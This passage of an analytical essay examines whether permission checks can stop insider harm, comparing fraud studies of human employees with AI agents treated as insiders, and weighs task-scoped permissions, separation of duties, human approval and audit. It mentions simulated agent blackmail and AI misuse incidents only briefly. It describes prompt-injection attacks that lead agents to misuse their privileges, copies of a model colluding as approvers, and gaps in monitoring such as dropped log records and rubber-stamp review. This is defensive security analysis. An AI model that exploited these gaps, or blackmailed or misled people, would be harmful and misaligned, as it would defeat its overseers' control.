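| 0 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 500 | 500 | 15% |
| 900 | 100 | 75% |
| 925 | 75 | 100% |

The share of incidents that involve entitled access rises as permission checks improve, and it would reach 100% if the checks worked perfectly. A high share could therefore mean that permissions are working well, or that few insiders try another route. We would need the number of blocked attempts to tell which, and none of the sources in the comparison reports it. Sohaib Akhter's failed login after his dismissal was a blocked attempt, and it probably appears in court records only because of what his brother did next.

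The 75 percent figure is still useful for deciding what to do next. In the example, better enforcement of the existing permissions could prevent at most 25 more incidents. Preventing the other 75 would take narrower permissions or another kind of safeguard.

The argument is also about harm, but these studies count incidents. The average losses that Cummings and colleagues report imply a total of about $61 million across their 80 cases, including $28 million from a single case. Entitled access could account for most of the losses or less than half, depending on whether the insider in that case used it.

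### Which way do detected and prosecuted cases push the figures?

The studies also leave out incidents that nobody noticed, and many that employers noticed but did not disclose. The true share of incidents in which insiders misused access they were entitled to could therefore be higher or lower than the studies found.

It could be too high because cases involving a colleague's password are harder to solve, and investigators may blame an outside hacker.

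The published share of insider incidents that involve misuse of entitled access could be too low, because such misuse looks like ordinary work. Suppose there are 300 incidents of this kind and 100 of other kinds, and employers detect 10 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. They will find 30 of each, so the published share will be 50 percent when the true share is 75 percent.

Prosecution probably lowers the figure as well. Cummings and colleagues suggest that whether victims go to the police depends partly on whether they need powers such as search and arrest to end the activity or get redress. An employer can stop a current employee by closing the account and dismissing them, but may need the police to stop a former employee who is attacking from home. Keeney and colleagues describe a city employee who lost a promotion to finance director and deleted files from his own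 and a coworker's computers the day before the new director started. The city let him resign under an agreement, and nobody charged him. The researchers learned of that case anyway, but they presumably never hear about many private settlements.

The published shares for fraud and theft are more likely too low than too high, because unnoticed misuse is probably more common than misuse that investigators attribute to the wrong route. This is a judgement, and no study has measured it.

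### What narrower permissions can stop

A permission check doesn't test for purpose, but it can test for facts that tend to go with a bad purpose. When the bank's loan processor raised her own loans, the software had no way to determine why she was editing them, but it could have checked whose loans they were.

Narrower permissions of this kind can stop misuse of excess access, but no permission compatible with the job can stop misuse of job-needed access.

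Cummings and colleagues write that restricting employees to the access their duties require might have prevented several of the cases they studied. In the same passage, they write that no amount of intrusion detection, database triggers (rules that run automatically when data changes) or system hardening "will defend against an insider with authorized access to data". These statements are compatible if the first is about access employees didn't need for their jobs and the second is about access they did need.

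The second statement is too sweeping, though. A database trigger could stop anyone from raising a loan that has no supporting documents. That would be a technical control, even though it enforces a business rule rather than a permission. The same study also recommends automated scripts for catching fraud.

Four of the study's own cases show where the division falls:

| Fraud | Access the job needed | What a narrower permission could have removed |
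|---|---|---|
| A loan processor raises her own loans. | Editing customers' loans | Editing her own loan, which would have prevented the fraud |
| Call-centre staff print customers' records for an accomplice. Losses exceed $2.2 million. | Reading the records | Printing, though they could still have copied details by hand |
| A branch manager gives an identity thief the details of 25 customers, and the thief's team withdraws $228,000. | Reading customers' accounts | Very little, since he passed the details on by phone and on paper |
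| A vice president charges personal expenses to a company card and invents invoices to cover cash advances. | Using the card | Cash advances, which company policy already forbade |

Only the first fraud depended wholly on excess access. In the second and fourth, tighter limits would have made the fraud slower or smaller. These are only illustrations, and nobody has published a figure for how common each kind is.

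Preventing misuse of access that people need for their jobs can be expensive and unpleasant. Cummings and colleagues know of a financial institution whose helpdesk and customer service staff need to read customers' records. To protect those records, it doesn't let the staff print anything or bring in pencil and paper, and supervisors watch them from a raised floor.

### The case for treating AI models as insiders

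In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should manage AI models much as they manage powerful employees. Engineers can't trace the behaviour of today's models to a particular piece of code, as they could with traditional software, yet companies give the models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

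Nadella compares models to insiders because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, not because models are malicious. Companies already establish who such actors are, limit their privileges, log what they do and contain the damage they could cause. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model. This follows a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

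Nadella's essay sets out seven principles, and permissions are only part of them. Companies should:

- avoid depending on a single model for an important outcome, or letting a model check its own work
- keep tamper-proof, readable evidence of every meaningful action
- test the whole system continuously, including how it fails
- decide for themselves what a model can access and do
- make audits independent of the model under review
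- assume that the model is compromised and contain it from the start
- tell those affected promptly when something goes wrong

*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) highlights the containment principle, under which an authorized person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task. Such a brake is useful against an agent that misuses access it needs for its job, because it doesn't depend on the agent exceeding its permissions, but someone has to notice the problem in time to use it.

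*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) is a memo from the AI safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network about AI models in American government agencies. Some of these models now run on classified networks. The memo calls the insider risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people.

The argument for treating AI models as insiders rests on a definition with two conditions. An insider has authorized access and takes actions that can do damage, whether or not the damage is intended. AI models now meet both conditions, but so would a faulty backup program with access to every server, and nobody would use security vetting and staff interviews to manage that program. The definition is a good reason to include models in insider-risk programmes, but it doesn't establish that they will do harm in the same ways as people,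 or as often.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which compares an AI safety case with British guidance on insider risk, is more cautious and calls a scheming AI only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. If an agent has no motivation, the risks that depend on scheming may never arise. The comparison also revealed risks that were missing from the safety case, such as an AI influencing employees or giving an outsider access to the company's systems and data.

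### How agents differ from employees

| | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| How long permissions last | Usually as long as the person holds the post | Can be a few minutes, for one task |
| What employers can record | Actions in the company's systems, but not reasons | Every action taken through its tools, often with written reasoning |
| Speed | Limited by reading and typing | Many actions a minute |
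| Copies | One | Many, probably with the same weaknesses |
| How an outsider can steer them | Bribery, threats or deception | Any text the agent reads |
| What deters them | Dismissal, prison, shame | Nothing clearly comparable |

The factors in the first two rows make agents easier to control than employees. An agent can request access before opening each record and lose it three minutes later, which a payroll clerk would find intolerable. Continuous logging of agents also raises fewer privacy objections, except where the logs contain people's data.

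The differences in the other rows make agents harder to control. The most serious is probably prompt injection. Bribing an employee takes time and money and risks exposure, whereas an attacker can plant an instruction in a document and wait for an agent to read it.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) measured how well such attacks work. The researchers combined each of 100 harmless requests with each of five planted instructions and ran the resulting 500 attacks on four language models. Agents that chose one step at a time misused their privileges in about 91 percent of attacks, and agents that wrote a plan first did so in about 79 percent. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, apparently because they were better at following complex instructions. The attacks were carefully crafted, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested,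 so the rates don't describe current agents in ordinary use.

No employer would expect four out of five employees to follow instructions that a stranger wrote on an invoice. Studies of human insiders therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents will misuse their access on an outsider's behalf.

### Permissions that last for one task

Noyan (2026), an independent researcher, gives the fullest recent defence of permissions in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Companies give an employee every permission the role might need because working out permissions for each task would be impractical. They often give agents the same broad set. But an agent's task arrives as written text, so another program can read it and grant only the permissions the task requires.

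Noyan tested this on 600 invented office tasks in a fictional company with six departments. The 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending outside email, were weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict which permissions each one needed, then tested it on the other 100.

| Arrangement | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
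|---|---|---|
| Every agent gets all 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Each department has its own limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Department limits plus permissions for each task | 84.4% | 23% |

Permissions for each task removed far more exposure than permissions for each role, but nearly a quarter of the tasks would have failed or needed a person to step in. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a limit of 10 percent for real use, and no version of the system met it. The 84.4 percent reduction also somewhat overstates the benefit, because it includes needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, and because it is measured against giving every agent every permission, which few companies do.

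In Noyan's figures, the average task kept permissions with a combined weight of 4.85 out of 31, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary. About 89 percent of the remaining exposure was therefore access the task needed. Task-based permissions can nearly eliminate excess access, but an agent that misuses access its task needs will still pass the permission check.

Noyan thinks the next improvement should come from finer permissions rather than a better model. The permission to read a database was the largest source of unnecessary risk because it covers both harmless and highly sensitive data. Splitting it by sensitivity would let a system grant access to the harmless data alone.

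*ToolFence* (2026) goes further and limits how an agent may use a permitted tool. For example, a payroll agent might be allowed to send one payslip to one employee, once, instead of being allowed to send any email. This matters because some attacks have the agent use an approved tool but change details such as the recipient. With the narrowest permissions, such attacks succeeded in 0 percent of cases on one benchmark and 5.95 percent on another, and the researchers report no loss of usefulness.

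A permission that names the recipient comes close to checking purpose. It works when someone has specified in advance exactly what the agent should do. It helps less when the task is open-ended or when the person giving the instructions is committing fraud, as with the fictional founder who had GPT-5.5 mislead his investors.

Training can also reduce an agent's use of unnecessary access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks to use only the authority each one required. The rate at which it exceeded that authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. They offer this training as an addition to permission controls, since it does not enforce a limit.

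Most agents don't yet work under such narrow permissions. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. Often the only person who could write a policy is a user with no security training. The paper concludes that least privilege is necessary against planted instructions but must be combined with other defences.

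### Does the conclusion follow?

The figures for human insiders don't show that permission-only safeguards will miss *most* harm by agents. They depend on how tight employers' permissions were, which crimes the researchers collected and whether the insiders still had jobs, and none of these factors carries over to agents.

The answer also depends on whether permissions are set for a whole role or for each task. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions, of which 50 would use access the task doesn't need, 30 would use access it does need, and 20 would work around a restriction. Role-wide permissions would let at least 80 through. Per-task permissions that removed all the excess access would let through the 30 and any successful workarounds, for a total of 30 to 50. The argument would therefore be right about role-wide permissions but wrong, or at best borderline, about per-task ones.

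The real proportions are unknown. The Replit and Kiro incidents both seem to have involved excess access, which suggests that companies could still gain a good deal from tighter permissions. The simulated blackmail, however, used only a mailbox the agent needed.

However narrow the permissions, a safeguard that relies on them alone will miss harm done with access the task requires. This weaker conclusion follows from how a permission check works, so it doesn't depend on the analogy with employees.

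### What separation of duties adds

Separation of duties can stop misuse of access that a job requires, because no single account can finish the harmful task. But as Cappelli and colleagues point out, it works only alongside least privilege. If the payroll clerk's account could also release payments, she could act without the manager, even if the work were officially divided between them.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents a system that divides an AI agent's work among four components. One drafts an action, another approves or refuses it under fixed rules, a third carries it out, and a fourth reviews the records. Each approval covers one exact action and works only once. In a benchmark of 313 cases, 98.3 percent of attacks succeeded when the agent acted directly, compared with 7.7 percent under this system.

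A good part of that fall came from the sandbox, which limits what a program can access on the computer. Without it, the rate was 30.8 percent. A sandbox is much like a permission rule, so the result supports using both together.

But the system also refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. Telling a model to ask first is simpler but much less effective. Jing instructed three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, and they still allowed 78 percent of the dangerous operations.

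Separation of duties works less well when people collude. Cappelli and colleagues studied cases where insiders altered data for money, and almost half involved another insider. Agents may have a similar problem when one approves another's requests. If both are copies of the same model, the second may approve a request for the same reason the first made it. Jing didn't test agents working together in this way. Using a different model, fixed rules or a person as the approver should help.

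### What human approval adds

Unlike a permission check, human approval lets a reviewer ask why the agent is proposing an action. The main drawback is the time it takes. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than eight hours, so the company has replaced one person's work with another's. The reviewer will probably also start approving actions without reading them later in the day.

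Requiring approval only above some threshold saves time, but Cummings and colleagues warn that an insider can stay below it, for example by keeping transactions under a $10,000 limit for manager approval. The longer frauds they studied averaged 132 separate thefts and losses of about $479,000, or roughly $3,600 a theft. For agents, it may work better to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a live database, whatever the sum involved.

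Narrow permissions also take up the attention of the people who approve an agent's actions. In Noyan's test, 23 percent of tasks lacked a permission they needed. If each of those tasks went to a person who got used to granting whatever the agent requested, the narrow permissions would gradually stop protecting anything.

### What audit adds

An audit can compare what happened with what should have happened, for example by checking a payroll against the people who work there. It doesn't slow the work down, and it can expose misuse of access that people needed for their jobs, even when every other check allowed it. Audits also uncovered more of the frauds in the 2012 study than any other method.

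But an audit comes after the event. That may be acceptable for a fraud that grows over years, since early discovery limits the loss, though it is much less useful against sabotage. Muneeb Akhter deleted 96 databases by hand in less than an hour, and an agent could do it faster. Actions like that have to be reviewed while the agent is working, with the power to stop it. Pistillo and colleagues recommend roughly this for government systems: continuous monitoring that reports and promptly blocks harmful actions.

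Continuous monitoring costs money, produces false alarms and depends on complete records. Jing found that the audit log silently lost 9.66 percent of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32 percent when eight did. A company with hundreds of agents writing to the same log might lose an entry it needed, a problem that an employer with a single payroll clerk would never have.
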